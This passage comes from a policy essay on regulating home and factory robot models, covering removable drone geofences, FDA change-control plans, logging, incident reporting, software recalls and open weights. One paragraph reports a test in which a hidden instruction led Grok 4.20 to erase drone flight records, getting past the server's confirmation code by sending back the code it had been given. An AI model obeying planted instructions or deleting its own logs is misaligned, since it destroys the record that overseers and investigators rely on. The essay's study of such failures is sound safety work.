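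The manufacturer can also remove the limit. The Chinese drone maker DJI introduced built-in flight restrictions in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature. DJI (2025) announced that its no-fly zones in the United States would become warning zones from 13 January that year, after similar changes in the UK and several EU countries in 2024. The company argued that regulation had matured, that remote identification now made enforcement easier, and that responsibility belonged with the operator. DJI could make this decision alone because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't require such limits, as the agency told Popular Science for *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*.

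The effect on safety is uncertain. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, predicts more flights into protected areas, but its data collection ended before the change. An earlier study from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University supports the prediction. According to the aviation news site AVweb, that study found that restricted zones did little to deter pilots unless the drone enforced them, and that warnings alone didn't seem to work.

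The old limits were far from complete, though. While they were still in force, ASSURE found that 48% of the flights it matched to the controlled area around Daytona Beach's airport went above the mapped maximum height, although some pilots may have had separate permission. A drone also hit a firefighting aircraft in California five days before the US change, but the pilots' association AOPA points out that the aircraft seems to have been outside the restricted area.

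Without built-in limits, regulators have to punish drone pilots after they break the rules. The FAA lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 operations between 2023 and 2025. Punishing violations afterwards would work even less well in homes, where no inspector can see the robot. If a humanoid qualifies for a lower tier because it can't move fast or enter an occupied room, the law should make that limit a condition of the tier, so that removing it triggers a new assessment.

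### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law lets makers avoid a full review of every update. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can submit a plan for future changes when it first applies for authorisation. The plan describes the changes, the effects they may have, and a protocol for developing and testing them. The FDA expects the protocol to cover data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application.

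*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose a lung disease. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and breathing capacity. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, having decided in advance that the new one could be at most 10 percentage points worse. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients who had the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. These gains could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a loss of 10 points. The old model remained in use for the 29 patients who had no breathing measurement.

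The method would suit Model R well, but the margin is too wide. A robot that breaks load limits in 1% of trials could break them in almost 11% after an update and still pass. A plan for robots would need a much tighter margin for dangerous failures, separate results for each robot type, and the old weights kept as a fallback.

These plans also don't cover new uses. Draft FDA guidance for medical devices in general requires changes to keep a device within its intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance*. A plan for the humanoid could therefore cover retraining on new kinds of crockery, but not lifting people. Most makers weren't using these plans in their early years. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

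EU law has part of this idea. Under the AI Act, if a high-risk system keeps learning, changes that its provider set out in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Machinery law also exempts planned changes, but its definition doesn't require the maker to say how it will test them, so the exemption is much easier to get than the American one.

### Logs and incident reports

After an accident, investigators need to know which weights the robot was running. The Machinery Regulation requires a record, kept for five years, of the versions of safety software loaded after the sale. It's unclear whether this requirement covers Model R in the fenced arm, where a separate controller protects people. A sensible log would cover every model version, along with speeds, forces and emergency stops, but wouldn't need video from the family's kitchen.

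The model must not be able to delete the log. In another test in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, a hidden instruction told the models to cut the motors and erase the flight records. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning mode off, erased the records in six of ten trials. The server required a confirmation code, but it had sent that code to the model, which returned it.

The grid's baseline pools incident reports across sectors by model version. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. A similar rule could make incident reports compulsory for robots in both homes and factories.

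Compulsory reports are good for counting accidents but often poor at explaining them. NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation, which also receives reports from drone pilots. One hobbyist, for example, reported flying over a restricted area by mistake. NASA warns that the data has statistical limits and says its real value lies in people's accounts of what happened and why. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, which gives them a reason to be honest. A similar promise might persuade a factory worker to admit to taping over a sensor.

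### Recall by software update

In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Both cars ran the same software, which misjudged how the pickup would move. Waymo finished updating its fleet about a month later and then filed a recall covering 444 vehicles. Sharing software led both cars to make the same error, but it also let Waymo repair every car without requiring customers to visit a garage.

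Tesla's recall of about two million cars that same month went less well. The regulator thought Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive, so Tesla sent out a software update with more warnings and checks. By April 2024 the regulator had opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars with the update had crashed. Owners had to switch on part of it themselves and could easily switch it off. A recall of home robots shouldn't depend on families to turn on a safety feature and leave it on.

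An update may also miss robots that are offline. If 95% of the humanoids connect on the first day, 2,500 of the 50,000 still run the faulty version. The maker could require robots to check for urgent recalls before each day's work and to start no new tasks if the check fails. This rule would be a nuisance when the internet is down, so it makes more sense for a heavy humanoid than for a toy.

Problems may also take a long time to appear. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. A robot maker that monitors closely for only the first three months after each release could miss many problems.

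### Which tools fail with open weights

Many of these tools depend on somebody controlling the copies. If Model R's developer publishes the weights, control passes to whoever runs them.

| Tool | Developer hosts the model | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a faulty version | Works for every connected robot | Fails, because existing copies keep running |
| Refusals trained into the model | Users can't edit the weights directly | Unreliable, because users can train them away |
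| Recall by update | Developer can switch all robots to a repaired version | Works only if the robot maker controls updates |
| Signed updates | Not applicable, since the robot receives no weights | Work if the robot rejects weights its maker hasn't signed |
| Speed and force limits in the motor controller | Work | Work unless the owner replaces or reprograms the controller |
| Incident reports by model version | Work | Partly work, because tuned or renamed copies are hard to link |
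| Pre-approved change plans | Can cover all the developer's updates | Don't bind people who modify their own copies |

EU lawmakers have accepted that developers can do less to correct a model once they have released it openly. In its July 2026 rules against AI-generated intimate images, the European Union says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how a provider distributes its system, and gives open-source releases as an example. By the same reasoning, the developer of an openly released robot model would have to publish a warning and repaired weights, but would not have to fix every copy.

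The robot maker would then have to do most of the work of keeping the robot within its tier. It can restrict its robots to weights it has tested and prevent the model from changing the speed limit. A hobbyist who builds an arm from parts and downloads Model R has no robot maker to do this, and may never receive a recall notice.
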